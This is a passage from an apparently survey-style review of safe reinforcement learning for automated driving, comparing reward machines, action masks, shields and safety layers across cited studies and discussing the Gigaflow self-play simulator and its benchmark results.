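The program adds the machine's current state to the agent's input, because otherwise the agent would receive different rewards in seemingly identical situations. Rules can also cover duration. For highway driving, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) includes a formula that is true only if the car has not driven fast for ten steps.

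Yan and colleagues combine a reward machine with a strict rule check. The machine has four states: keeping the lane with a safe gap, keeping the lane without a safe gap, changing lanes with safe gaps to all four surrounding vehicles, and changing lanes without them. The reward is the car's speed divided by the desired speed in the two safe states, and zero in the two unsafe ones. For example, a car driving at 8 m/s when the desired speed is 10 m/s earns 0.8 per step if its gaps are safe.

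These states follow from the vehicles' current positions and the target lane, so the machine needs little memory. But the reward for leaving the highway divides the task into stages. Half of it comes from the machine, a quarter from reaching the lane next to the exit and a quarter from reaching the exit. A collision deducts 320 points.

The rule check is a table that lists the allowed actions for each combination of safe and unsafe gaps. The agent can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. It consists of 11 deep Q-networks, called experts. One chooses among all four actions, four choose among three, and six choose between two. If the first network's choice isn't allowed, the system switches to the network that lacks that action, and repeats this until a choice is allowed. Only the selected network stores the step for training.

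This design has two weak points. First, when every gap is too short, the table's fallback is to hold the car's speed, which nobody has verified as a fail-safe action. Second, in the published algorithm, each network's learning target takes the maximum over all of that network's actions, including ones the table may forbid in the next state. As with Q-masking, this can inflate the estimates.

Yan and colleagues tested the framework in CARLA, with 500,000 training steps and at least 100 test episodes per condition. In the "forced lane changes" scenario, vehicles in the next lane sometimes cut in when the car comes close. The agent with a rule check takes the highest-valued action that passes.

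| Scenario and measure | Plain DQN | Lagrangian DQN | DQN with rule check | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes: training without collision | 0% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Two lanes: test without collision | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging: training without collision | 0% | 84.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Merging: test without collision | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging: task success | 59.3% | 57.1% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
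| Exiting: training without collision | 0% | 18.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Exiting: test without collision | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Exiting: task success | 0% | 0% | 42.3% | 80.2% |
| Forced lane changes: training without collision | 0% | 79.2% | 75.5% | 100% |
| Forced lane changes: test without collision | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |

The Lagrangian agent crashed during training in every scenario, as expected, because its constraint only caps an average. It also did worse than plain DQN in the merging and exiting tests, so learning the penalty automatically doesn't always produce a better one.

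In ordinary traffic, the simple rule check prevented nearly all collisions. The full framework helped mainly with exits and forced lane changes. Much of the improvement in forced lane changes came from a better rule check. Yan and colleagues added mapping functions that adapt the rules to other road layouts and to vehicles between lanes. This raised the share of forced-lane-change tests that the agent with the simple check completed without a collision from 38.0% to 87.5%.

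The reward machine contributed less to safety. Removing it from the full framework reduced the share of those tests without a collision from 92.9% to 87.1%. The average test reward fell more sharply, from 155 to 70.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Plain DQN crashed in every merging episode during training but in fewer than 3% of tests. The full framework never crashed during training with forced lane changes but crashed in 7% of tests. The task was also easier than real highway driving, because the car drove at no more than 10 m/s and the simulator supplied the exact position of every vehicle.

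### Masks with degrees

There isn't always a sharp line between a gap that is large enough for a lane change and one that is too small. A *fuzzy mask* rates how permissible an action is from 0 to 1, instead of simply allowing or forbidding it. The rating might be 0 for gaps up to 20 metres and 1 from 40 metres, rising evenly in between, so a gap of 25 metres gets 0.25.

The program multiplies the policy's probabilities by these degrees and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the policy changes left with probability 0.5, keeps the lane with 0.3 and changes right with 0.2. If the left change has a degree of 0.25 and the other two actions have a degree of 1, the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. The agent still gains some experience of tight gaps, and its behaviour doesn't switch abruptly at a single distance.

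But the agent can learn to cancel this kind of mask. Multiplying a probability by 0.25 before rescaling is the same as subtracting 1.39 from the action's score before the softmax. If tight lane changes earn more reward, training can raise their score by 1.39 and restore the original probability. The agent can cancel any degree except zero, so experts who need a guarantee have to keep the degree at zero for every unsafe gap and grade only the larger gaps.

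### Action sets that grow during training

Designers can also begin with few actions and add more as the agent improves. In *Growing Action Spaces*, Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) define a series of action sets, each containing the one before, and learn a separate value estimate for each. For driving, the first set might contain only hard braking, steady speed and strong acceleration, with gentler braking and acceleration added later.

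Experience from a small set is also valid for the larger ones, so an off-policy algorithm can use it to train all of their estimates. Each new action also starts with the estimate of a similar action, its parent:

Q(larger set, a) = Q(smaller set, parent of a) + Δ

Δ is a learned correction that starts near zero. The schedule shifts gradually from one set to the next. Halfway through a transition, half the episodes use the smaller set and half use the larger one.

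Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on two simple control tasks in which the agent loses points for applying force. With the finest action set from the start, the agent almost never found the goal and learned to save force. With the coarsest set, it found the goal but wasted force. With the growing set, it found the goal early and then learned to reach it with less force. In battles with 50 to 100 units a side in the video game StarCraft, growing sets also beat training with only the coarsest or only the finest of the three sets. Adding a fourth set slightly lowered final performance.

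A car may eventually need continuous steering and acceleration. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) presents a form of Q-learning that, in a preliminary experiment, moved from a few extreme actions to the full continuous range.

The best possible return can't fall when the action set grows, because the agent can ignore the new actions. But an agent in training doesn't yet know which ones to ignore. Suppose accelerating at 2 m/s² has an estimated value of 8, and the designers add 3 m/s². The new action's estimated value starts near 8 even where it would hit the car ahead, and without a rule check the agent learns this by crashing. The experiments didn't measure safety, so they don't show how often this would happen. The early sets also don't depend on the traffic, so a set without gentle braking lacks it even where it is the safest choice.

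### Shields that change with new data

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use evidence from training to decide when to loosen a restriction. The program is given the states that can follow each action but not their probabilities. It counts outcomes during training, estimates a range for each probability and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

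By default, the shield assumes the worst case within these ranges and allows an action if the agent could still avoid a violation for 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. An optimistic version assumes the best case instead. For example, if an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the default shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

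A cautious shield can keep the agent from collecting the data needed to show that an action is safe. The agent must pass the lorry 72 times without a crash before the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the crash probability falls below 5%, and the shield would block most of those passes. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps on average and pick any action at random, which is acceptable in a simulator but hardly on a road.

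Each version was run 100 times in five small environments, none of which involves driving a car. In two, confining exploration to allowed actions kept the agent from finding better routes. In three, reward dropped after the shield was updated, most clearly the first time, because the policy had learned under different restrictions. Reward recovered as the agent adapted.

The difference between a shield and a penalty is clearest in an environment with two roads. One is safe, while the other earns more reward but carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. Agents with only a penalty took the risky road, and 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe after training. The default shield eliminated unsafe episodes, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. A shield with a lookahead of only 75 steps let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were again unsafe.

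More cautious estimates didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the agent first found an imperfect route and used it often, which narrowed the range of possible risks for that route. Less familiar routes still had wide ranges and looked more dangerous in the worst case, so the shield kept the agent on the route it knew even where a safer one might exist. A driving agent could get stuck in the same way if most of its data came from waiting behind lorries and hardly any from passing them.

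## Measured effects on training speed, collisions and task success

The highway experiment by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff compares restricted and unrestricted training more fully than any other driving study here. After training, the researchers removed the safety layer from the agents that had trained with it and added it to those that had not, which separates what the agents learned from the layer's direct effect on their driving.

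The traffic came from 5.1 hours of recordings on German highways. The researchers used 80% of the scenarios for training and the rest for testing. They trained two kinds of network with PPO. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) has three layers of 128 neurons and receives only the current state. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network also keeps information from earlier steps, such as whether the car ahead has been slowing down. Training took one million steps with the safety layer and three million without it, and only the agents without it caused collisions during training.

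### Swapping the safety layer after training

| Training | Test | Collisions, LSTM | Collisions, MLP | Goal reached, LSTM | Goal reached, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer | Without layer | 1.3% | 0.8% | 95.0% | 97.1% |
| With layer | With layer | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | 75.4% |
| Without layer | With layer | 0% | 0% | about 87% | about 87% |
| With layer | Without layer | 23% | 27% | about 70% | about 36% |

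The paper gives the last two goal rates only as reductions of 25% and 62% compared with unrestricted training. These could be percentage points or relative reductions, but the two readings give goal rates less than two points apart.

With the layer removed, agents that had trained with it collided at least 17 times as often as agents that had trained without it. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff explain that the restricted agents had never experienced dangerous situations or the penalties that come with them. In about 37% of scenarios, the MLP agent neither collided nor reached its goal. The layer also removes lane changes that would take the car off the road, so this agent may never have learned to avoid them.

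Adding the layer to agents trained without it removed their collisions and lowered their success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. They then did as well as the LSTM agent trained with the layer and about 12 points better than the MLP agent trained with it. For the LSTM network, the whole loss of success therefore seems to come from driving with the layer, not from training with it. For the MLP network, training with the layer seems to have lowered success further, though that agent also had only a third as much experience.

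Restriction during training did not produce a better final policy in either case. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff still see faster convergence as a reason to train with the layer.

The layer lowers success mainly in dense traffic, where the areas that other vehicles could reach leave the car little room. On average, the agents drove at almost the same speed as the human drivers in the recordings. The task was also fairly easy. The human drivers changed lanes in about one scenario in ten, so roughly nine goals in ten were in the car's starting lane. The success rates are therefore a weak measure of how well the agents change lanes.

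### Fewer steps but more computing time

The layer increased the average training step from 0.112 to 5.46 seconds, making it about 49 times as long, so even with a third of the steps, training took about 16 times as much computing time.

Restricted training would take no longer than plain training if each step took at most 0.34 seconds, three times as long as a plain step. That limit lets the layer add about 0.22 seconds per step, but it added 5.35. It would have to run about 24 times faster before the reduction in steps shortened training.

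In the later study of city junctions, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff trained restricted agents for 500,000 steps in about 24 hours on a single processor thread, or about 0.17 seconds per step. They simplified the calculation of safe states, considered only two fail-safe manoeuvres, and normally let the agent make a new decision only every ten time steps. The hardware and task differed from those in the earlier study, so the training speeds are only roughly comparable.

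The reduction in training steps is itself uncertain, because the reward curves favour the restricted agents by construction. The layer keeps a restricted agent from following too closely, so the agent never incurs the penalty for doing so, however poor its policy is. An unrestricted agent at half the safe gap loses 10 points per step. If the program adds up the reward at every 0.04-second step of the recordings, the agent loses 250 points in one second at that distance, more than twice the reward for reaching the goal.

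Part of the early difference between the curves therefore comes from the layer rather than from faster learning. The number of lane changes also settled sooner in the restricted agents, which is some evidence that they learned faster, although the layer limits lane changes too. A cleaner comparison would pause training at regular intervals and test both policies under the same conditions, either with or without the layer.

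### City junctions, where the full check cost most

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff used recordings from the Bendplatz, Frankenburg and Heckstraße junctions in Aachen. They trained on 70% of about 5,000 scenarios. The baseline agent had the simple mask against pointless actions but no safety checks.

They also trained agents with only half of the safety layer, either the lane check or the junction check. The lane check covers distances to other vehicles in the current lane and during lane changes. The junction check keeps the car out of areas that crossing traffic could reach. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal in the test, with collisions in brackets.

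| Agent | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both checks | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

With both checks, the agents caused no collisions but reached fewer than a third of their goals. The gap to the baseline stayed between about 20 and 40 percentage points throughout training, so this experiment showed no sign of faster learning. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff mainly blame the cautious parameters.

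The lane check alone did better than the baseline at two of the three sites. At Bendplatz, it raised success by 9.9 points and lowered collisions by 2.2 points, so avoided crashes can explain only a small part of the gain. The researchers conclude that the agent learns better when it has fewer and safer actions to choose from. But the check was also active during the test and may have steered the car towards better choices then. Without a swap like the one on the highway, the two effects can't be separated.

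At Heckstraße, the lane check slightly lowered success and raised the collision rate from 1.4% to 2.4%. The test set had only about 290 scenarios, so the increase is about three crashes.

### Correcting planned trajectories on the highway

Wang and Althoff tested a form of projection in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*. The policy plans two seconds of driving rather than choosing between a few manoeuvres. Each 0.04-second step has one value for speed control and one for steering, which makes 100 numbers. The safety layer predicts where other vehicles could go, calculates where the car could drive without hitting them, and finds the safe trajectory closest to the one the policy proposed.

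Wang and Althoff trained PPO agents on highway recordings lasting 40 seconds each. The unrestricted agent crashed or left the road in almost every episode during the first third of training. The restricted agent never did either, and it converged much faster. They report that the safety guarantee didn't impair the agent's performance, which contrasts with the results of both studies by Krasowski and colleagues.

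The reward in the reported runs had no penalty for short gaps, so it favoured the restricted agent less than the reward in the 2020 experiment did. The researchers also plotted how often each agent reached its goal, a measure that doesn't depend on penalties.

A preliminary test suggests that the layer helped so much because it lets an untrained agent earn the reward for reaching the goal from the start of training. Wang and Althoff had the car choose its actions at random while the layer corrected them, and the car reached the goal in 24% of 2,816 scenarios. Without the layer, an untrained agent mostly crashes instead of earning that reward.

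The same test showed that in about one scenario in six, the car started in a position from which the layer couldn't find a safe plan for the car's speed. Wang and Althoff removed these scenarios and kept 2,352. This is reasonable for testing the layer under its own assumptions, but a car on the road may face such positions.

The layer took an average of 473 milliseconds per check, but the car is supposed to replan every 400 milliseconds. At that speed, a million checks in sequence would take about five and a half days. The researchers note that using only the core C++ code, without the Python interfaces, could reduce this time.

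### Masks that limit only the steering

The studies described so far restrict actions because of other traffic. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon) restricts only how much the steering can change from one step to the next. Its masks don't encode traffic laws or check for collisions, so the study is about learning speed rather than safety.

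The agent is trained with PPO in CARLA. Each action combines a steering value with one of two throttle settings. The full action space has 11 steering values from −0.5 to 0.5, which makes 22 actions. *Dynamic masking* keeps these 22 actions but allows only steering values within 0.2 of the current one. *Relative steering* lets the agent change the current value by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2. If the current value is 0.1, both methods allow −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A third method always allows the same five steering values, from −0.2 to 0.2.

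The researchers measured how many steps each agent needed to reach 60% of the best average reward that any method achieved. They then tested the agents on 11 routes, with five episodes on each.

| Method | Steps to target | Several turns | One turn | Straight | Full training route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative steering | 1.02 million | 50% | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Fixed set of five | 1.41 million | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
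| Full action space | 1.88 million | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Dynamic masking | 2.75 million | 50% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Dynamic masking took 46% more steps than the full action space, while relative steering took 46% fewer. Away from the ends of the steering range, both methods allow the same movements, so the difference must come largely from how they represent actions. In relative steering, "steer a little further left" means much the same at any steering angle, so the agent may have to learn it only once. With dynamic masking, the network has to learn separately for each angle which of its 22 outputs is a small correction.

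Training with relative steering wasn't always quick. A version with a steering range from −1 to 1 reached the target after 1.66 million steps but completed none of the episodes on routes with several turns.

The success rates are less precise than they look. The trained agents always took their most probable action, so the five episodes on a route often ended the same way. Dynamic masking's 25% success rate on the one-turn routes, for example, probably means the agent completed one of the four routes every time. Over all 55 episodes, the full action space, the fixed set and dynamic masking each succeeded 35 times, and relative steering 43 times. Delavari and colleagues show a single learning curve for each method, so differences between training runs could explain some of these gaps.

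### Simple checks in simulated traffic

In *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN agent to choose between keeping its lane and changing left or right, while a conventional controller handled the speed. A rule-based check predicted the positions of nearby vehicles as if they would keep their speed and lane, and cancelled a lane change if the predicted distance to one of them fell below a threshold. Training lasted 100 laps of a 6.9-kilometre highway with up to 12 other cars. The researchers then tested each policy for ten laps.

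| Policy | Average speed | Lane changes per lap | Laps without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices with collision check | 44.6 mph | 152.6 | 6 of 10 |
| Hand-written lane-change rules | 45.2 mph | 8.4 | 6 of 10 |
| DQN | 46.2 mph | 37.4 | 2 of 10 |
| DQN with rule check | 47.0 mph | 8.8 | 8 of 10 |

The agent with the rule check was safer than plain DQN and slightly faster. If the two policies were equally safe, a gap in collisions this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The agent beat the hand-written rules by only two laps, which could easily be luck. The check did not guarantee safety, since the agent still crashed in two laps out of ten. The check's predictions don't cover a driver who brakes or changes lanes.

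The exact baseline is unclear. Wang and colleagues write that all four policies used the same low-level corrector. If so, plain DQN also had the check during the test, and the difference would have to come from training. But then it would be hard to explain why the random policy, with the same check and four times as many lane changes, crashed less often than the trained one.

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, built a filter that keeps a car away from a stationary obstacle by correcting its steering. The minimum distance depends on where the car is pointing:

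r = R/(σ·cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)

Here R is the radius of the forbidden area, σ is a setting between 0 and 1, and ξ is the car's direction relative to the obstacle. With R = 4 metres and σ = 0.48, the filter, which doesn't brake, allows a car pointing directly away from the obstacle to be as close as 4 metres but requires one pointing straight at it to stay 7.7 metres away.

In CARLA tests with individual pedestrians as obstacles, the filter reduced collisions with them by 99.4% to 100%. Agents that trained without it earned 28% less reward over the same number of episodes. Ferlez and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter improves sample efficiency. However, if crashes end episodes early, agents without the filter train for fewer steps. That may explain some of the 28% difference, so a comparison over equal numbers of steps would be more convincing.

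### Learning to drive without the shield

The thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Job Zoon, tests whether an agent must depend on its shield. One of the thesis's two shields predicts the next state and rejects an action if that state is unsafe. The other compares the action with what a cautious reference driver would do, and allows a larger difference when the road ahead is clear. In traffic, the reference driver is the Intelligent Driver Model with a minimum gap of 30 metres and a headway of 4 seconds.

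Zoon's agents could learn from rejected actions in two ways. With *fabricated experiences*, the program records each rejected action as if it had caused a crash, and also records what the car really did. Alternatively, the program adds a term to the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. This term grows when the network gives a high value to an action that the shield would reject.

In CARLA, Zoon trained five agents for each version and tested each for 100 episodes. The table shows the results for following other vehicles in a single lane. The versions in the last four rows all used the shield that predicts the next state.

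| Training | Shield during test | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | No | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.5 m/s |
| Reference-driver shield, fabricated experiences | No | 0 | 6.0 ± 0.1 m/s |
| Fabricated experiences | No | 0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 m/s |
| Changed loss | No | 0 | 7.0 ± 0.2 m/s |
| No learning from rejections | No | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 ± 3.6 m/s |
| No learning from rejections | Yes | 0 | 6.5 ± 0.7 m/s |

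Agents that learned from rejected actions drove without collisions after Zoon removed the shield, and did better than agents that had learned from real crashes. Zoon suggests this is because the shield rejects actions more often than an unrestricted agent crashes, which gives the agent more examples of danger. Agents that did not learn from rejections still proposed a forbidden action about one time in three at the end of training.

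The changed loss gave the highest speed but was less reliable. One training run failed because of a numerical error, and Zoon replaced it.

Restricting these agents' actions had little effect on how fast they learned. In the simpler scenario, driving straight on an empty road, the restricted agents received higher rewards at first, but the unrestricted agents caught up within the 200 training episodes. In traffic, the two groups' reward curves did not clearly differ. Early in training, however, an unrestricted car would have crashed within a few hundred metres, so the restrictions would have been very important in a real vehicle.

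Penalizing an agent for blocked actions doesn't always stop it from depending on the shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent controls a snake and tries to cut off an enemy snake. Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers tested the current policy in 1,000 games without a shield. Agents trained without a shield did better in these tests than agents trained with one, even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for every blocked action.

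The researchers suggest that the penalty may have been confusing because the shield blocked actions that could lead to a violation later, as well as those that caused one immediately. In Zoon's traffic scenario, danger depends mainly on the gap between the two cars and their speeds, which is probably easier to learn. Judging several vehicles at a junction may be closer to the snake game in this respect.

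Another option is to phase the shield out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that agents rely too heavily on a shield that is suddenly removed. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences of forbidden actions. At a probability of 0.8, the shield lets through one forbidden action in five. The paper suggests this for rules whose violation is unfortunate but not critical to safety. For collisions, it would make sense only in a simulator.

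### When restriction speeds up learning

An agent learns to reach a goal more quickly if it reaches the goal often enough to learn from the reward. Early in training, the chance of this is roughly

chance of surviving the episode × chance of reaching the goal after surviving

Restricting the agent's actions raises the share of episodes it survives but can lower how often it reaches the goal in those episodes. Suppose an untrained agent survives 6% of its episodes and reaches the goal in a fifth of those, or 1.2% of all episodes. If the rules raise survival to 90% but make the agent so cautious that it reaches the goal in only a tenth of the episodes it survives, it succeeds in 9% of all episodes, 7.5 times as often. Later in training, the unrestricted agent might survive 98% of episodes and reach the goal in 97% of those. Perfect survival would then raise success by only about two percentage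 points, while any added caution that kept the agent from reaching the goal would directly lower it.

This would explain why the highway agents learned in fewer steps with the layer but ultimately reached fewer goals. It also fits the trajectory study by Wang and Althoff, where unrestricted agents hardly ever survived at first and restriction helped greatly. In the CARLA tests by Yan and colleagues, plain DQN never took the highway exit, while the agent with a simple rule check took it in 42% of tests.

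The full safety layer had the opposite effect at the Aachen junctions. The baseline already survived most episodes, and the junction check ruled out many ways to reach the goal. When the check rejected every ordinary action, the car followed its fail-safe plan and the agent lost 10 points, so much of the agent's training experience may have been stopping.

Similar differences appear outside driving. Pranger and Könighofer tested an agent in an environment where an opponent tries to catch it. Without a shield, the agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. With the shield handling avoidance, the agent was free to learn the actual task. By contrast, *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) describes a robot arm that learned slightly faster without a shield than with one, even though it collided dangerously in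 about 20% of unshielded episodes. Both versions finished with a success rate of about 65%. Despite the collisions, the unshielded arm evidently had enough successful episodes to learn from.

A restriction also has no direct effect where every action is safe. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *safe* if all actions have an acceptable risk, *critical* if only some do, and *dangerous* if none does. Their shield removes actions only in critical and dangerous states. On an empty highway, nearly every state is safe, so restriction can do little to reduce the experience the agent needs. In dense traffic, many states are critical, so restriction can prevent more crashes, but an overcautious check can also block useful actions more often.

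The number of actions a restriction forbids is, on its own, a poor predictor of how much faster an agent will learn, because the way the restriction changes the learning problem also matters. Delavari and colleagues' dynamic mask removed more than half of the actions at every step but slowed learning, while De Cooman and colleagues' bounds on speed and position cut the number of training steps from about 800,000 to 200,000.

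### How many training runs, and what kind of traffic

Reinforcement learning depends on chance because it uses random starting values for the network and random actions during exploration. Researchers therefore repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine this randomness. Zoon used five runs per version. The two studies by Krasowski and colleagues report no spread between repeated runs. A difference of 46 percentage points between a restricted agent and its baseline, as at Heckstraße, is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps of 4 to 10 points in the same studies are less certain.

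A single training run can give a misleading picture of a shield's effect, as an experiment with 30 seeds shows. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) tested a shield on MountainCar, a small task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With SARSA, an algorithm related to Q-learning, the shield raised the number of runs without a safety violation from 9 to 30, but the number in which the car ever reached the goal fell from 23 to 20.

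If a researcher had trained just one agent of each kind, only the unshielded agent would have reached the goal 26% of the time, and only the shielded agent 16% of the time. Either result could have looked like a clear effect of the shield. With DQN, the shielded agents reached the goal in more runs than the unshielded ones, so a result for one algorithm may not hold for another.

Recorded traffic creates a different problem, because the car behind can't react if the agent brakes where the human driver didn't. When Wang and Althoff tested random actions with their safety layer, 11.5% of scenarios ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. The studies by Krasowski and colleagues leave such crashes out of their collision rates. That is fair for judging who caused a crash, but it leaves out part of the risk if a restricted car brakes more often than drivers behind it expect.

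The same recordings can also make restriction look worse than it is. Recorded cars never slow down to let the agent change lanes, as human drivers might. A cautious agent then misses its goal while waiting for a gap that real traffic might have opened. Simulated drivers that react to the agent would remove this problem, but the results would then depend on how realistically they react.

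## Learning from scratch with very large amounts of simulated driving

Self-play is one way to get traffic that reacts to the agent. Copies of the policy drive the other vehicles, so the traffic improves along with the agent. The largest published example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple. It does not forbid any action in any traffic situation, and it lets the agents crash as often as they need to while learning.

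### How Gigaflow simulates traffic

Gigaflow represents roads as simple shapes and vehicles as moving rectangles, and it produces no camera images. Each step therefore takes so little computation that one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) can run 38,400 separate worlds at once, with up to 150 agents in each. The agents train on eight town maps with 136 kilometres of road in total, which the program stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants. Training then works as follows:

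1. The program places agents at random on the road and gives each one a destination and up to three waypoints.
2. Every 0.3 seconds, each agent receives its own speed and position, the nearby lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the positions and speeds of the 20 nearest road users. It doesn't receive their goals or driving styles.
3. The policy picks one of 12 actions for each agent, combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration.
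4. The simulator moves all the agents, checks for collisions and other violations, and computes each agent's reward.
5. PPO updates the policy using the experience of all the agents.

In Gigaflow, the same network controls every road user, so a single pass computes the actions of all the agents. Its inputs include the vehicle's size and how strongly it responds to throttle and steering. Pedestrians are modelled as very small vehicles. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists this shared model of motion among Gigaflow's limitations, and *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate dynamics, rewards and goals.

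A full training run simulates over a trillion steps, or about 9,500 years of driving, and covers 1.6 billion kilometres. It takes under ten days on the eight-GPU machine. At the reported rate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000.

Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, agents in the leftmost lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion, all the agents got through reliably.

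### Penalties that differ from driver to driver

An agent earns 1 point for reaching each waypoint and 1 for reaching its final goal. It loses c + 0.1v points for a collision, where v is its speed in m/s and c is a weight between 0 and 3 that the program draws for each agent at the start of an episode. At 10 m/s, an agent with c = 3 loses 4 points and an agent with c = 0 loses 1. An agent also loses between 0 and 3 points for leaving the road. Smaller terms cover comfort, lane position and direction of travel.

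Each agent receives its own weights as inputs, so a single policy learns many driving styles, from cautious to reckless. An agent can't observe the other agents' weights, so it has to be ready for any of these styles. After training, the researchers can choose a style by setting the weights, without retraining the policy.

An agent is penalized between 0 and 1 point for crossing the stop line at a red light. The paper's overview also lists a penalty for running stop signs, but its detailed definition of the stop-line penalty mentions only red lights. An agent with a low weight on the red-light penalty will run a red light if that gets it to its goal sooner.

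Even careful agents would have an incentive to run a red light if the wait were long, because the discount factor of 0.999 per step makes later rewards worth less. Suppose an agent expects 3 points from the rest of its drive. A ten-second wait lowers their value by about 0.1 points and a one-minute wait by about 0.54. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore deter the agent from running the light to avoid the ten-second wait, but not the one-minute wait. So Cusumano-Towner and colleagues let no red light last longer than ten seconds in training. They report that the policy also waited at much longer red lights in the benchmarks, and attribute this to the policy being reactive. It has no memory, so its decisions can't depend on how long it has already waited. If the agent had been barred from crossing the line on red, training would not have needed the ten-second limit.

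The researchers also deliberately make some agents drive badly. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. PPO doesn't learn from these agents' own experience, but the other agents have to learn to avoid them. Restricted training, by contrast, keeps the agent out of danger, which is why the highway agents trained with a safety layer crashed in about a quarter of tests without it.

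### Discarding uneventful driving

Once the agents can drive, most steps are uneventful. A car on a clear, straight road earns almost the same return that the value network predicted, so the advantage is close to zero and the step hardly changes the policy. Gigaflow discards such steps before the update. It tracks a moving average of the largest absolute advantage in each batch and drops every step whose absolute advantage is below 1% of that average. If the average is 2 points, for example, it drops every step with an advantage between −0.02 and 0.02.

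The filter removes about 80% of the steps. Simulating a step takes less computation than learning from it, so the filter raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. In a comparison using about 30% of the full computing budget, agents trained without the filter levelled off at a much lower score on one of the CARLA benchmarks and ran out of time on up to 5% of their goals.

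The filter and a rule check both raise the share of useful experience. A rule check does this by preventing crashes, while the filter removes ordinary driving after the simulator has generated it and keeps crashes and near misses, which tend to have large advantages.

### Results on the benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without further training. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recordings of real traffic, but the Intelligent Driver Model controls the other vehicles.

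| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The policy had trained on distorted versions of the CARLA maps, but the nuPlan and Waymax roads were new to it. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers made one by combining progress, collisions and leaving the road. The policy was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed each collision and judged that the policy was at fault in five and could have avoided them. In most of the others, the policy's car started in a collision or another vehicle drove into it.

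Of these benchmarks, CARLA is the main test of whether an agent stops at red lights, because nuPlan's score doesn't account for them. On the Leaderboard routes, Gigaflow ran 0.01 red lights per kilometre, so the penalty worked well there.

In a separate test of self-play, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. An incident was a collision or leaving the road, so running a red light didn't count. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but the two figures aren't comparable. The self-play test measured how reliably cautious copies of the policy drive among themselves. All 50 vehicles in each world were copies with their weights set for safety. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, used regular traffic lights, and made every vehicle appear 10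 centimetres larger on each side.

### A simpler reward for larger batches

*CaRL* also trains an agent without restricting its actions, but among the simulator's own traffic rather than in self-play. It builds on Roach, an earlier PPO agent for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for speed, position and direction, and a hand-written planner supplies the desired value of each.

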